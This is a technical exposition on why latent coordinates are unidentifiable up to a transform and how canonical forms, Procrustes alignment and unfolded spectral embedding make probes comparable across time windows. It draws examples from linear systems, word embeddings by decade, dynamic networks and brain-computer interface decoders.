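The modal form separates the system into its independent modes. When the eigenvalues of A are real and distinct, a change of coordinates makes A diagonal, so each coordinate evolves on its own. A complex pair of eigenvalues gives a 2 × 2 block that rotates and shrinks two coordinates together. The oscillator is already in this form in its original coordinates. Neural encoders can use similar normal-mode coordinates, as a later section describes.

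Diagonalisation alone leaves the order of the modes free, along with the scale and sign of each real mode. A complex pair has more freedom, because rotating its plane by any angle doesn't change its block of A. The phase of the oscillation is therefore arbitrary, and a probe for x₂ is subject to the full rotation problem. To remove this freedom, an analyst can require the input to enter each real mode with weight 1 and each pair as (1, 0), fix the direction in which each pair rotates, and sort the modes by the size of their eigenvalues.

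Sorting fails when two eigenvalues are closer than their estimation error. If two real modes have eigenvalues of 0.90 and 0.88, sorting will put them in the opposite order in some windows. A probe trained on one mode then reads the other, and its R² is −1 if the two modes are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Colliding eigenvalues cause a more serious problem. The polynomial λ² − 1.8λ + 0.8099 has roots 0.91 and 0.89, and changing the last coefficient to 0.8101 gives 0.9 ± 0.01i. The companion matrix barely changes, but the modal form switches from two separate decays to a slow rotation. The modal coordinates are also almost redundant near the collision. With roots 0.91 and 0.89, they differ by only 0.02 times the first companion coordinate, so a probe for that coordinate needs weights of 50 and −50, which magnify noise. At the collision, no diagonal matrix can represent the system.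 The Jordan form, which extends the diagonal form to matrices that cannot be diagonalized, is discontinuous there, as Hazewinkel and Kalman (1976) note in *On invariants, canonical forms and moduli*.

The modal form can have an advantage when the dynamics change. Suppose the oscillator slows from a twelve-step to an eighteen-step cycle, with the same damping, while x₁ and x₂ keep their physical meaning. In companion coordinates, the correct weight for x₂ falls from 0.450 to 0.308, so the old probe overestimates x₂ by 46 per cent and its R² is 0.79. In the normalised modal form, the old probe remains exact because the coordinates are still x₁ and x₂. A different label could favour the companion form. Comparing windows with different dynamics therefore requires an assumption, beyond the choice of canonical form, about which quantities keep their meaning.

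### The balanced form

The Ho-Kalman algorithm already returns an approximately balanced model. The exact definition uses two matrices called *Gramians*:

W_c = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(A²)ᵀ + …

W_o = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (A²)ᵀCᵀCA² + …

Both sums converge if the system is stable. W_c measures how strongly inputs drive each direction of the state, and W_o measures how strongly each direction affects later recordings. A similarity transform changes them to TW_cTᵀ and T⁻ᵀW_oT⁻¹, so the eigenvalues of their product stay the same. The square roots of those eigenvalues are the *Hankel singular values*, and the balanced form uses a T that makes both Gramians diagonal with these values on the diagonal.

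The balancing transformation is T = Σ^½UᵀL⁻¹, where W_c = LLᵀ and LᵀW_oL has the eigendecomposition UΣ²Uᵀ. If the Hankel singular values are distinct and in descending order, only the sign of each coordinate remains free. Requiring each entry of C to be positive, for example, fixes the signs unless an entry is close to zero.

| | Companion | Modal, normalised | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of A | (0, 1), (−0.81, 1.559) | (0.779, −0.450), (0.450, 0.779) | (0.708, −0.456), (0.456, 0.851) |
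| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.003, −0.080) |
| C | (−0.779, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.003, 0.080) |
| Probe weights for x₂ | (0.450, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.080, 1.003) |

The oscillator's Hankel singular values are 2.95 and 2.25. The 2 × 2 Hankel matrix in the previous section had smaller singular values, 1.54 and 0.13, because it contained only the first few responses. The "balanced" coordinates computed from that matrix therefore differ from those in the table. Ho-Kalman can give comparable coordinates across windows only if the Hankel matrix is the same size in every window.

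When Hankel singular values are equal, the axes are free to rotate, as they are with equal singular values in subspace identification. Lightly damped oscillators have nearly equal Hankel singular values. If the oscillator kept 0.99 of its amplitude at each step instead of 0.9, the values would be 25.4 and 24.9, which are 2 per cent apart, and small errors could rotate the axes substantially. The modal form works well for this system because its eigenvalues are far apart, but the balanced form is better when eigenvalues merge.

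The balanced form is also less sensitive to the scale of the input. Halving the actuator's effect enlarges the balanced coordinates by 41 per cent instead of doubling them, because the form divides the change evenly between B and C. The old probe's R² is then 0.83.

### Bayesian identification in canonical coordinates

Unconstrained coordinates are a drawback in Bayesian analysis, where the goal is to describe every parameter value compatible with the data. In *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification*, Bryutkin and colleagues compared two ways of doing this for systems with one input and one output. One treated every entry of A, B and C as unknown, and the other estimated only the coefficients of the controller companion form.

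They first simulated 400 time steps from a two-state system. With unconstrained matrices, the posterior of the parameters had several peaks and strong correlations. The posterior of the companion coefficients had a single, roughly Gaussian peak. To check where the extra peaks came from, they applied random orthogonal transformations to samples from the companion posterior. Many of the resulting plots closely resembled the unconstrained posterior, which suggests that most of its complexity came from the choice of coordinates.

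Extra peaks make averages misleading. In a test with 50 time steps, the most probable parameter values reproduced the recording reasonably well in both versions. The average of the unconstrained parameters, however, gave an almost constant trajectory, because it lay between the peaks and described none of the plausible systems. The damped oscillator shows how this happens. Averaging the matrices of its two fits entry by entry cancels the off-diagonal entries of A and leaves eigenvalues of 0.590 and 0.969, so the averaged model's response to a unit input decays without oscillating, although both original models oscillate.

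Sampling was also slower in the unconstrained form. Bryutkin and colleagues compared the two forms on 20 random two-state systems, with records of 50 to 1,250 steps, by measuring *effective sample size per second*, the equivalent number of independent draws produced per second of computing. The companion form did better, and its advantage tended to grow with the length of the record, to nearly a thousandfold. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the coordinates, because the priors also differed. The unconstrained version had an independent standard normal prior on every matrix entry, while the companion version allowed only stable systems.

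Bryutkin and colleagues define a *canonical projection*, which maps every minimal model (one with the smallest possible state dimension) to its canonical representative. A prior on the full matrices then induces a prior on the canonical parameters. They prove that, with these matching priors and bounds on the size of the matrices, the full and canonical parameterisations give the same posterior for every invariant. The canonical form therefore loses no information about the system's behaviour. The projection has no natural inverse, because there is no uniform probability distribution over all invertible T.

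They also prove a Bernstein–von Mises theorem for the companion form. As the record grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian whose width shrinks as one over the square root of the record length. The proof assumes known noise covariances, the correct state dimension and a sufficiently varied input. The theorem fails for the unconstrained version because, with more data, the posterior concentrates on the whole set of equivalent models instead of a single point.

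Poorly conditioned systems remained harder to estimate even in canonical form. One test system had well-balanced Gramians, and another was built so that one direction dominated, with the largest eigenvalue making up more than 95 per cent of the total. Over 15 noise realisations of each, the second system had less efficient sampling and somewhat larger coefficient errors. For both systems, the posterior mean was considerably more accurate than a Ho-Kalman estimate converted to the same coordinates.

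A prior may be placed on the eigenvalues, for example to favour slow decay. Converting it to a prior on the companion coefficients requires dividing by the product of the differences between eigenvalues. This product goes to zero as two eigenvalues approach each other, which can make the sampler numerically unstable.

### Companion structure for nonlinear observations

The companion form can also constrain an encoder when the recording is an unknown nonlinear function of the state, such as a video of a machine. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems*, consider a hidden quantity q that follows

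q(t+n) = a₁q(t) + a₂q(t+1) + … + aₙq(t+n−1) + b u(t)

The latent state x(t) contains q(t), …, q(t+n−1), so its transition matrix is a companion matrix with a₁, …, aₙ in the bottom row. The observation is g(x(t)), where g is unknown but differentiable and never maps two states to the same observation.

The analyst trains an encoder f together with a companion matrix Â. The objective is to make f of the next observation equal Â times f of the current one, plus (0, …, 0, b̂)u(t), where b̂ is any nonzero constant chosen beforehand. If a₁ and b are nonzero and the aᵢ do not sum to 1, then at the minimum of the objective Â equals the true transition matrix and

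f(g(x)) = (b̂/b) x

The learned state therefore equals the true state up to one scale factor, which is much stronger than identifiability up to an arbitrary invertible map.

In the proof, the experimenter can apply different inputs from the same state, and n successive inputs can push the state in every direction. The derivative of f∘g must therefore be the same everywhere, so f∘g is a linear map plus a constant. The positions of the zeros and ones in the two companion matrices then force the linear map to be a multiple of the identity, and the condition on the sum of the coefficients removes the constant. The damped oscillator satisfies this condition, since its coefficients add up to 0.749. A frictionless body does not, so its learned state can have an unknown offset.

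The theorem implies that encoders trained separately on two windows would give probes the same coordinates, even if the camera had moved between windows, as long as b and the chosen b̂ stayed the same. If b changed, only one number would need correcting.

However, the assumptions are demanding: the dynamics are noiseless, the analyst knows n, each observation reveals the complete state, and the experimenter can try different inputs from many starting states. A laboratory robot might nearly meet them, but a passive recording of brain activity would not. Zhang and Xie extend the approach to some nonlinear systems, in which the coefficients depend on the state, and again recover the state up to scaling.

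### Why no single form covers every system

With several inputs and several outputs, every canonical form has a discontinuity somewhere. Hazewinkel and Kalman proved most of this result. They showed that with two or more inputs, no continuous canonical form covers all controllable systems, a class that includes systems with unobservable states. They left open the case of minimal systems, which are both controllable and observable, with several inputs and several outputs. Continuous forms exist for all controllable systems with one input, where the companion form is continuous, and for minimal systems with one output.

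A one-state example settles that case for real-valued systems. The state has a fixed eigenvalue, two inputs with weights B = (cos φ, sin φ), and two outputs with the same weights in C. The system's behaviour depends on φ only through the products of the weights, cos²φ, cos φ sin φ and sin²φ. Increasing φ from 0 to 180 degrees reverses the sign of all the weights, which returns their products to their starting values, so φ = 0 and φ = 180 degrees describe the same system.

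A canonical form multiplies the state by a nonzero number t(φ), and it must give the same result at both ends of the path. B changes sign between the two ends, so t must too. A continuous t would pass through zero, where the transformation isn't invertible, so every canonical form must be discontinuous somewhere on the path. Adding states with distinct eigenvalues and fixed weights extends the argument to any state dimension.

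Suppose an analyst scales B to length 1 and makes its first entry positive. In one window the fitted weights are (0.01, 1), and in the next they are (−0.01, 1), perhaps only because of estimation noise. The rule leaves the first model unchanged and reverses the second to (0.01, −1). The two windows are almost identical, but their latent coordinates now have opposite signs. A probe trained on the first has an R² of −3 on the second, as after the 180-degree rotation in the first section. If the true first weight is close to zero, the sign of its estimate may vary randomly between windows, and a probe trained on an even mixture of the two orientations learns a weight of zero.

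Aligning each window with the previous one avoids sudden jumps. But if φ drifts slowly through 180 degrees, the system returns to its starting point with its latent coordinate reversed, even though no pair of neighbouring windows would show a problem.

A safer approach is to choose a rule whose discontinuity lies far from the data. Hazewinkel and Kalman divide the controllable systems into overlapping regions, each with its own continuous form. With two states and two inputs there are three regions, because the analyst can build the coordinates from both columns of B or from either column and its product with A. Each choice fails only where its two vectors become parallel. If all the fitted windows lie well inside one region, the analyst can use that region's form for all of them.

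Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, found a similar obstruction when the rule acts on data instead of model matrices. They looked for a continuous rule that turns every rotated copy of a *point cloud*, an ordered list of points in space, into the same standard copy. In two or more dimensions, no such rule exists when there are at least as many points as dimensions. If the rule must also remove reflections, none exists when there are more points than dimensions. Continuous rules do exist for smaller clouds.

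A window's latent trajectory is also an ordered list of points, one for each time step, almost always with more time steps than latent dimensions. Standardising the trajectories directly, without using A, B and C, therefore runs into the same obstruction. Hazewinkel and Kalman allow every invertible T, while Dym and colleagues allow only rotations and reflections. Both theorems concern rules that must work for every case, so a continuous rule may still exist for the windows in a particular study.

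Dym and colleagues also prove that if such a rule is discontinuous, some continuous function applied after it gives a discontinuous result. They restore continuity by averaging the function's output over several standardised copies, with weights that change smoothly with the input. This averaging does not restore a linear probe's accuracy near a sign flip, because z and −z get similar weights there and their predictions cancel.

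### Comparable coordinates and nonlinear labels

Even when a canonical form works perfectly, the label may not be a linear function of its coordinates. For example, the label could be the energy of the damped oscillator, x₁² + x₂². If the states are Gaussian with mean zero, the energy is uncorrelated with every linear function of the state, so the best linear probe has an R² of 0 in any linear coordinates.

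The same problem arises when a probe uses the companion coefficients to predict a property of the whole window. For an oscillating two-state system, the fraction of the amplitude that remains after each step is √a₀, which is 0.9 when a₀ is 0.81. A straight line approximates this well over a moderate range of a₀. But the number of steps the amplitude takes to fall to 37 per cent of its initial value is −2/ln a₀, which is far from linear in a₀. It is 9.5 when a₀ is 0.81, 19 when a₀ is 0.90 and 99 when a₀ is 0.98. A linear probe that fits the first two values would predict about 27 steps for the third.

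## Word vectors trained by decade and network embeddings computed by snapshot

Linguists and network scientists also fit separate latent coordinates to each period, but they usually compare periods by *alignment*, estimating the coordinate change between two fitted spaces and undoing it. A *word embedding* gives each word a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Linguists who study changes of meaning often train one embedding per decade. Network scientists compute one vector per node for each *snapshot*, the network of links observed in one period. Most of these methods have no transition matrix that could connect the periods.

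### Training objectives and cosine similarity

Popular methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn two vectors for every word, a word vector w and a context vector c for its appearances near other words. In word2vec, the probability that a word and a context really occurred together, as opposed to being paired at random, is a logistic function of cᵀw. Replacing every w with Tw and every c with T⁻ᵀc changes nothing:

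(T⁻ᵀc)ᵀ(Tw) = cᵀT⁻¹Tw = cᵀw

Any invertible T therefore gives an equally good embedding. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that the same is true of GloVe and of latent semantic analysis, an older method that factorises a table of word counts.

The usual tests of an embedding, however, rely on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two word vectors. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve it. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Shrinking the second axis by a factor of ten gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), whose cosine is 0.98. Stretching the context vectors to compensate leaves the training objective unchanged, but two unrelated words now look like synonyms. In 300 dimensions, T has 90,000 degrees of freedom, and 45,149 of them change cosines without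 changing the objective.

Carrington and colleagues measured the effect on WordSim-353, a list of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosines of the word vectors. They applied an invertible T to existing GloVe and word2vec embeddings to make the sum of wwᵀ over all words equal the identity matrix, which is always possible. GloVe's score rose from 0.601 to 0.641, while word2vec's fell from 0.700 to 0.645. Word2vec's lead shrank from 0.099 to 0.004, although neither model's fit to its training text had changed. On a second list, SimLex-999, the same condition raised both scores by about 0.03.

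A search for the best scaling factor for each of the 300 axes raised word2vec's WordSim-353 score to 0.797. The search used the test pairs themselves, so this result shows how far T can move a score but does not establish that the rescaled embedding is better.

The mismatch doesn't affect a least-squares probe retrained in each decade, but the full coordinate change, including any stretching, affects a probe trained in one decade and used in the next. If two decades differ only in their coordinates, imposing the condition on wwᵀ in both removes the stretching, as standardising the latent vectors did in the first section. The coordinates then differ only by an orthogonal matrix, which an analyst can estimate.

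### Orthogonal Procrustes alignment

Let X hold the later decade's vectors and Y the earlier decade's, with one row for each word that occurs in both. *Orthogonal Procrustes* alignment looks for the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖², the sum of squared distances between matching rows. Since Q preserves lengths,

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

and only the last term depends on Q. With the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, the trace becomes tr(ΣZ), where Z = VᵀQᵀU. Z is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1, and the trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values. It reaches that maximum when Z is the identity, which gives

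Q = UVᵀ

An invented example uses two-dimensional vectors for three words. "Wheat" and "news" keep their meanings, while "broadcast" moves from the direction of "wheat" (sowing seed) to that of "news". The later training run also happens to return coordinates rotated by 90 degrees.

| Word | Earlier decade | Later decade | Later, aligned on "wheat" and "news" | Later, aligned on all three words |
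|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheat | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (1.98, −0.25) |
| news | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.25, 1.98) |
| broadcast | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.12, 0.99) |

For the two stable words, XᵀY has rows (0, −4) and (4, 0), and Q has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which undoes the quarter-turn exactly. Adding "broadcast" changes the rows of XᵀY to (−1, −4) and (4, 0). The least-squares Q then overshoots by 7 degrees, because the extra rotation reduces the squared error for "broadcast" by more than it adds for the stable words. As a result, the stable words appear to have moved 7 degrees, and "broadcast" appears to have moved 83 degrees instead of 90.

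One word has little influence on the alignment in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, but a shift shared by many words can rotate the whole alignment. Aligning only on stable words avoids this, provided the analyst knows which words are stable. Q cannot undo a stretch, whichever words are used to fit it.

### Changes of meaning and alignment error

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) used orthogonal Procrustes to align word2vec embeddings of successive decades and measured how far each word had moved. They derived statistical laws of semantic change from the results (Rettenmeier, *Word Embeddings*, 2020). One, the *law of conformity*, is that rarer words change meaning faster. Dubossarsky and colleagues (2017) objected that the laws were artefacts of unstable embeddings. Training the same method twice on the same text can give noticeably different vectors, even after correcting for the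 arbitrary rotation.

Noise alone could produce such a law. Suppose that no word changes meaning, that every true vector has length 1, and that each decade's estimate has an independent error with an expected squared length of 1,000/n, where n is the number of times the word occurs. In a high-dimensional space, the errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true vector, so the cosine between a word's two estimates is about 1/(1 + 1,000/n). The apparent change, one minus the cosine, is then 0.01 for a word with 100,000 occurrences, 0.09 for one with 10,000 and 0.5 for one with 1,000. Procrustes alignment cannot remove this pattern because it applies the same rotation to every word.

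An analyst can estimate the size of the artefact by randomly splitting one decade's texts into two halves, training word vectors on each, and aligning the two sets. Any movement between the halves is error. Movement between decades is evidence of semantic change only if it exceeds the movement between halves for words of the same frequency.

Rettenmeier trained more than 10,000 models on Wikipedia text in seven languages to characterise the instability of word vectors, then reduced it by aligning and averaging several training runs. With the averaged vectors, he reports separating real change from artefacts in a large historical corpus and confirming the law of conformity. Averaging repeated runs on one corpus removes the randomness of training but not the error from having few examples of a rare word, because every run uses the same examples. It therefore only partly protects his confirmation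 of the law from the frequency effect.

### Joint training and fixed context vectors

Training all decades together can make alignment unnecessary. If each word has a separate vector in every decade but the same context vector throughout, the context vectors act as a common readout. In the first section's example, a common readout fixed only the direction that the instrument recorded, but an embedding's thousands of context vectors normally cover every direction, so all decades share one T.

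Fixing the context vectors requires assuming that contexts keep their meaning. If "wireless" comes to mean something new, a model with a fixed context vector for it has to represent the change by moving the vectors of the words that appear near it.

A *dynamic prior* is a softer constraint that makes each word's vector likely to lie close to its vector in the previous period. Rotating one decade's vectors on their own would move every word and lower the prior probability. But the prior doesn't rule out such a rotation, and it also shrinks sudden real changes towards zero.

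In *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) remove the ambiguity within a single embedding. They study the Bayesian version of word2vec, whose usual prior penalises long vectors. This penalty rules out most stretches but still allows rotations. In two dimensions, the posterior distribution of a word's vector therefore forms a ring around the origin. Its mean is zero, so averaging all plausible embeddings gives no information about any word.

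To remedy this for a K-dimensional embedding, they hold K linearly independent context vectors at fixed values, which removes all K² degrees of freedom in T. They prove that the restricted model can still produce the same likelihoods and that no two of its parameter settings are equivalent. In practice, they take the fixed values from an ordinary point estimate, and they found that the choice of which words' vectors to fix made no difference to the results.

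With the ring gone, the posterior mean becomes a usable embedding. On speeches from the US Congress, with 50 dimensions and 100,000 observations, its held-out log-likelihood was −0.765, compared with −0.893 for the single most probable embedding. With five million observations, the two were nearly equal, at −0.655 and −0.663. The sampler's uncertainty estimates were also accurate. In a simulation with a million observations, its 90 per cent intervals for co-occurrence probabilities contained the true value 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for mean-field variational inference, the standard fast approximation. Those probabilities do not depend on T, so this comparison tests the sampler, not the fixed vectors.

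Yrjänäinen and colleagues fitted each corpus as a whole. Their method would extend naturally to decades, because holding the same K context vectors at the same values in every decade would put the separately trained embeddings in a canonical form with common coordinates. The use of those K words would have to stay the same across decades. If the use of one changed in some decade, the error would spread to every vector in that decade.

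### Random dot product graphs

In a *random dot product graph*, each node i has a latent position xᵢ, and nodes i and j are linked with probability xᵢᵀxⱼ. If X holds the positions as rows, the matrix of link probabilities is P = XXᵀ. Rotating all positions by an orthogonal Q gives

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = P

Stretching the embedding would change P, because the same matrix supplies both factors and there are no separate context vectors to cancel the stretch. The ambiguity group is therefore smaller than for word vectors, but each snapshot still has its own arbitrary rotation or reflection.

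The standard estimate, *adjacency spectral embedding*, takes the leading eigenvectors of the observed link matrix A and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue's magnitude. Suppose a network has two equally large communities, and nodes link with probability 0.5 within either community and 0.2 between them. In the next snapshot, the probability within community 1 falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes. A node in community 2 keeps the same link probabilities, but its noise-free position moves from (0.59, −0.39) to (0.69, −0.14). Procrustes alignment reduces this false movement from 0.27 to 0.07. The rest remains for the same reason that "broadcast" disturbed "wheat".

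### Unfolded spectral embedding

*Unfolded adjacency spectral embedding* avoids the problem by computing a single decomposition for all snapshots. Gallagher, Jones and Rubin-Delanchy (2021), in *Spectral embedding for dynamic networks with stability guarantees*, describe the steps:

1. Place the link matrices side by side to form one wide matrix (A₁ | A₂ | …).
2. Compute its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ and keep the d largest singular values.
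3. Form VΣ^½ and cut it into one block of node vectors per snapshot.

Since V equals the transposed wide matrix times UΣ⁻¹, the block for snapshot t is

Yₜ = AₜUΣ^−½

The matrix UΣ^−½ is the same for every snapshot, so it works as a shared linear encoder that turns a node's row of links into a vector, much as TimeCluster projected every short window onto one basis. Two nodes with the same link probabilities therefore get the same noise-free vector, even if they come from different snapshots.

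The table compares the methods on the two-community example. The last two rows concern a linear probe that estimates a node's probability of linking to community 2, fitted on the first snapshot and applied to the second.

| | Separate embeddings | Procrustes-aligned | Unfolded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1, first snapshot | (0.59, 0.39) | (0.59, 0.39) | (0.48, 0.48) |
| Community 1, second snapshot | (0.35, 0.28) | (0.41, 0.18) | (0.29, 0.07) |
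| Community 2, first snapshot | (0.59, −0.39) | (0.59, −0.39) | (0.55, −0.23) |
| Community 2, second snapshot | (0.69, −0.14) | (0.63, −0.32) | (0.55, −0.23) |
| Prediction for community 1 (true value 0.20) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Prediction for community 2 (true value 0.50) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Real link matrices are noisy. Gallagher and colleagues prove that, as the network grows, the estimated vectors approach the noise-free ones up to a single orthogonal matrix. Every snapshot shares this matrix, so the ambiguity does not harm a probe applied across snapshots. The proof covers a fixed number of snapshots, and they note that updating the embedding as new snapshots arrive would be computationally difficult.

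A simulated network of 1,000 nodes in four communities illustrated the result. Between two time steps, communities 1 and 2 merged, community 3 changed, and community 4 stayed the same. The unfolded embedding placed communities 1 and 2 together and kept community 4 in place. Embedding each time step separately also placed communities 1 and 2 together, but it moved community 4. Omnibus embedding, another joint method, kept community 4 in place but failed to place communities 1 and 2 together.

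Davis, Gallagher and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Powerful Framework for Stable Dynamic Network Embedding*, extended the guarantee to almost any embedding method whose results do not depend on the order of the nodes. They treated the wide matrix as one larger network, in which a fixed copy of each node links to the time-stamped copies of the others, and embedded that network with an ordinary method such as node2vec. In a simulation with one changing and one unchanged community, both unfolded methods kept the unchanged community's embedding still. Procrustes alignment and GloDyNE, which starts each snapshot's training from the previous result, reduced the false movement seen with separate embeddings but did not remove it.

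The guarantee can weaken when an analyst rescales the links first. *Unfolded Laplacian Spectral Embedding* (2025) normalises them by each node's expected degree, which is its expected number of links. Its theorem guarantees that a node with unchanged behaviour keeps the same position over time only if the network's expected degrees also stay the same.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Random Dot Product Graphs as Dynamical Systems*, raises a more basic objection. Unfolding assumes that each node has a fixed identity and a time-varying activity, whereas in a random dot product graph the latent position itself may move. Without noise, Aₜ becomes XₜXₜᵀ, so the unfolded vectors are

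Yₜ = Xₜ(XₜᵀUΣ^−½)

and the matrix in brackets depends on t. Relative to the latent positions, the unfolded coordinates can still change from snapshot to snapshot. A probe for link behaviour carries over, but a probe for latent position may not.

For example, if the link probability between the two communities rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while both probabilities within communities stay at 0.5, the angle between the communities' latent positions shrinks from 66 to 37 degrees. Even if only community 1's latent position moved, community 2's unfolded vector moves from (0.46, −0.38) to (0.60, −0.13), because its links have changed. Determining which community moved requires information beyond the networks, such as a rule for how the positions move or a set of nodes known to be stationary.

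### Learning how latent positions move

Dalla Riva asks whether an analyst could learn such a rule, written as a differential equation for X, from a series of networks. Some motion leaves no trace in the data. If all positions rotate about the origin together, their velocity is XΩ, where Ω is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that Ωᵀ = −Ω. The link probabilities then change at the rate

XΩXᵀ + XΩᵀXᵀ = 0

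Dalla Riva proves that these common rotations are the only unobservable motions if the positions span all d dimensions. Attraction, repulsion, and rotations that differ between nodes generally change the link probabilities.

Estimating velocities by subtracting successive embeddings fails because each embedding has its own arbitrary rotation. Shortening the time step makes this worse, since the real movement shrinks but the rotation does not. Aligning each snapshot with the previous one removes most of the rotation, but small alignment errors accumulate roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

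Even with perfect data, the aligned positions may come back rotated when the link probabilities go through a cycle, much as the one-state system in the previous section came back with its sign reversed. This is called *holonomy*. It does not occur when the rule of motion is a polynomial in P, because the eigenvectors of P then stay fixed, but it can occur near the paths of diffusion, in which each node moves towards the nodes it links to. Dalla Riva shows that, with two latent dimensions, suitable cycles of networks can produce any angle of rotation.

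His proposed solution is to search for the rotations and the rule of motion together. Given the embeddings X̂ₜ, a time step δ and a family of candidate rules f, the analyst minimises

Σₜ ‖X̂ₜ₊₁Qₜ₊₁ − X̂ₜQₜ − δ f(X̂ₜQₜ)‖²

over f and all the rotations Qₜ. The right rotations should make each step match the velocity that the rule predicts.

An identifiability theorem supports this idea. Suppose that the true motion is dX/dt = NX with N symmetric, so that any two nodes influence each other equally. If the analyst's coordinates also rotate over time, the apparent positions X̃ follow

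dX̃/dt = NX̃ + X̃Ω

where Ω is the skew-symmetric matrix of the false rotation. Could some other symmetric matrix Ñ explain this motion without Ω? Multiplying by X̃ᵀ from the left shows that it could not. X̃ᵀÑX̃ and X̃ᵀNX̃ are both symmetric, but X̃ᵀX̃Ω is symmetric only when Ω is zero. Requiring symmetric dynamics therefore excludes every rotation that varies with time and leaves one constant rotation, which all snapshots share.

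The theorem assumes continuous time and noise-free positions, and Dalla Riva gives several reasons why it does not yet yield a reliable algorithm. The embedding error of each node shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of nodes, so it can be as large as the real movement between snapshots. A search that alternates between fitting the rule and fitting the rotations may then reinforce its own errors. A flexible family of rules can also fit false rotation. For polynomials in P, successive powers become nearly redundant, and large coefficients that almost cancel can fit the artefacts. A narrower family would not fit them but might exclude the true rule. Holonomy is a further difficulty, and more data cannot remove it.

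The problem becomes tractable if the analyst knows that some nodes do not move. Procrustes alignment on these *anchor* nodes can match every snapshot directly to the first, so errors do not accumulate. In simulations with 200 nodes and two latent dimensions, Dalla Riva found that five or more anchors brought the alignment error close to the noise level of the embedding. Step-by-step alignment, which uses all the nodes, was about 2 per cent more accurate than anchor alignment over series of up to 50 steps, but about 13 per cent less accurate over 200 steps.

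The consequences were larger when he used the positions to learn a rule of motion. In a second simulation, 100 of 200 nodes were anchors and the others spiralled towards the centres of their communities. He trained a small neural network to learn this motion from the embeddings. The mean squared error of the learned velocities was about 0.0006 with anchor alignment, 0.0076 with step-by-step alignment and 0.44 with no alignment. Only the alignment differed, so inconsistent coordinates account for the gap. The learned rule was nonlinear, but a linear probe has the same problem because it also has to read one quantity from coordinates that rotate between snapshots.

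Alignment did not matter for a rule that depends only on invariants. In the first simulation, the positions followed a polynomial in P with two coefficients, which Dalla Riva could estimate directly from the link probabilities. The standard error of the first coefficient stayed near 0.008 regardless of the number of anchors.

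## Brain-computer interface decoders used on later days

A brain-computer interface records neurons through implanted electrodes and converts their activity into commands for a cursor, a robotic arm or a paralysed limb. The *decoder*, which does this conversion, is often a linear probe that predicts hand velocity or force. Researchers train it while the user makes or attempts known movements. They may have to retrain it once or more every day because its accuracy falls as the recordings change (Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues, 2025, *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics*).

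An electrode that records one neuron on Monday may record another on Friday, whereas words and network nodes keep their identity from one period to the next. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* attributes this *turnover* in recorded neurons to small movements of the electrode tip, changes in the surrounding tissue, and neurons that become active or fall silent. Turnover can happen within days or even hours, so a decoder can fail on a later day even if nobody has refitted a model.

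### From spike counts to a latent state

Neurons signal with brief voltage spikes. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) counted these spikes in 30-millisecond bins, took the square root of each count and smoothed the result over time. They then used PCA to reduce the signals from about a hundred electrodes to between 8 and 15 latent coordinates. They ran PCA separately for each day, so each day had its own axes.

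*Factor analysis* also reduces the counts to a few coordinates, but it estimates the noise at each electrode separately. It models the vector y of counts in one bin as

y = Cz + d + noise

The latent state z has independent standard normal entries, and d holds the average counts. Each row of C contains one electrode's *loadings*, its responses to the latent coordinates. If Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances, the counts have covariance CCᵀ + Ψ, and the best estimate of the state is

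ẑ = Cᵀ(CCᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹(y − d)

For any orthogonal matrix Q, replacing C with CQᵀ leaves the covariance unchanged and changes the estimate from ẑ to Qẑ. The latent states estimated on two days can therefore differ by a rotation or reflection, even when the neurons and behaviour are the same.

Latent dynamical models add a rule that links successive states, so the estimate for one bin also draws on earlier bins. The rule does not determine the axes, even if it changes over time. Mudrik, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) for learning the latent components*, demonstrate this for a model that builds the transition matrix at each step from a fixed set of matrices f₁, …, f_M:

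y(t) = D x(t)

x(t) = [c₁(t) f₁ + … + c_M(t) f_M] x(t−1)

The coefficients c vary over time, and only a few are active at once. For any invertible U, the coordinates z(t) = U⁻¹x(t) give an equivalent model:

y(t) = (DU) z(t)

z(t) = [c₁(t) U⁻¹f₁U + … + c_M(t) U⁻¹f_MU] z(t−1)

The coefficients c are the same in both versions, so this ambiguity affects a probe on the states but not one on the coefficients.

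### Sparsity as a constraint on the axes

Mudrik and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the latent state is *sparse*, meaning that most of its entries are zero at any moment. They penalise the sum of the entries' absolute values. Rotating the state (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty from 1 to 1.41. Reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs leaves the penalty unchanged, so those ambiguities remain. The readout matrix D also needs a fixed scale, because otherwise shrinking every state and enlarging D would lower the penalty.

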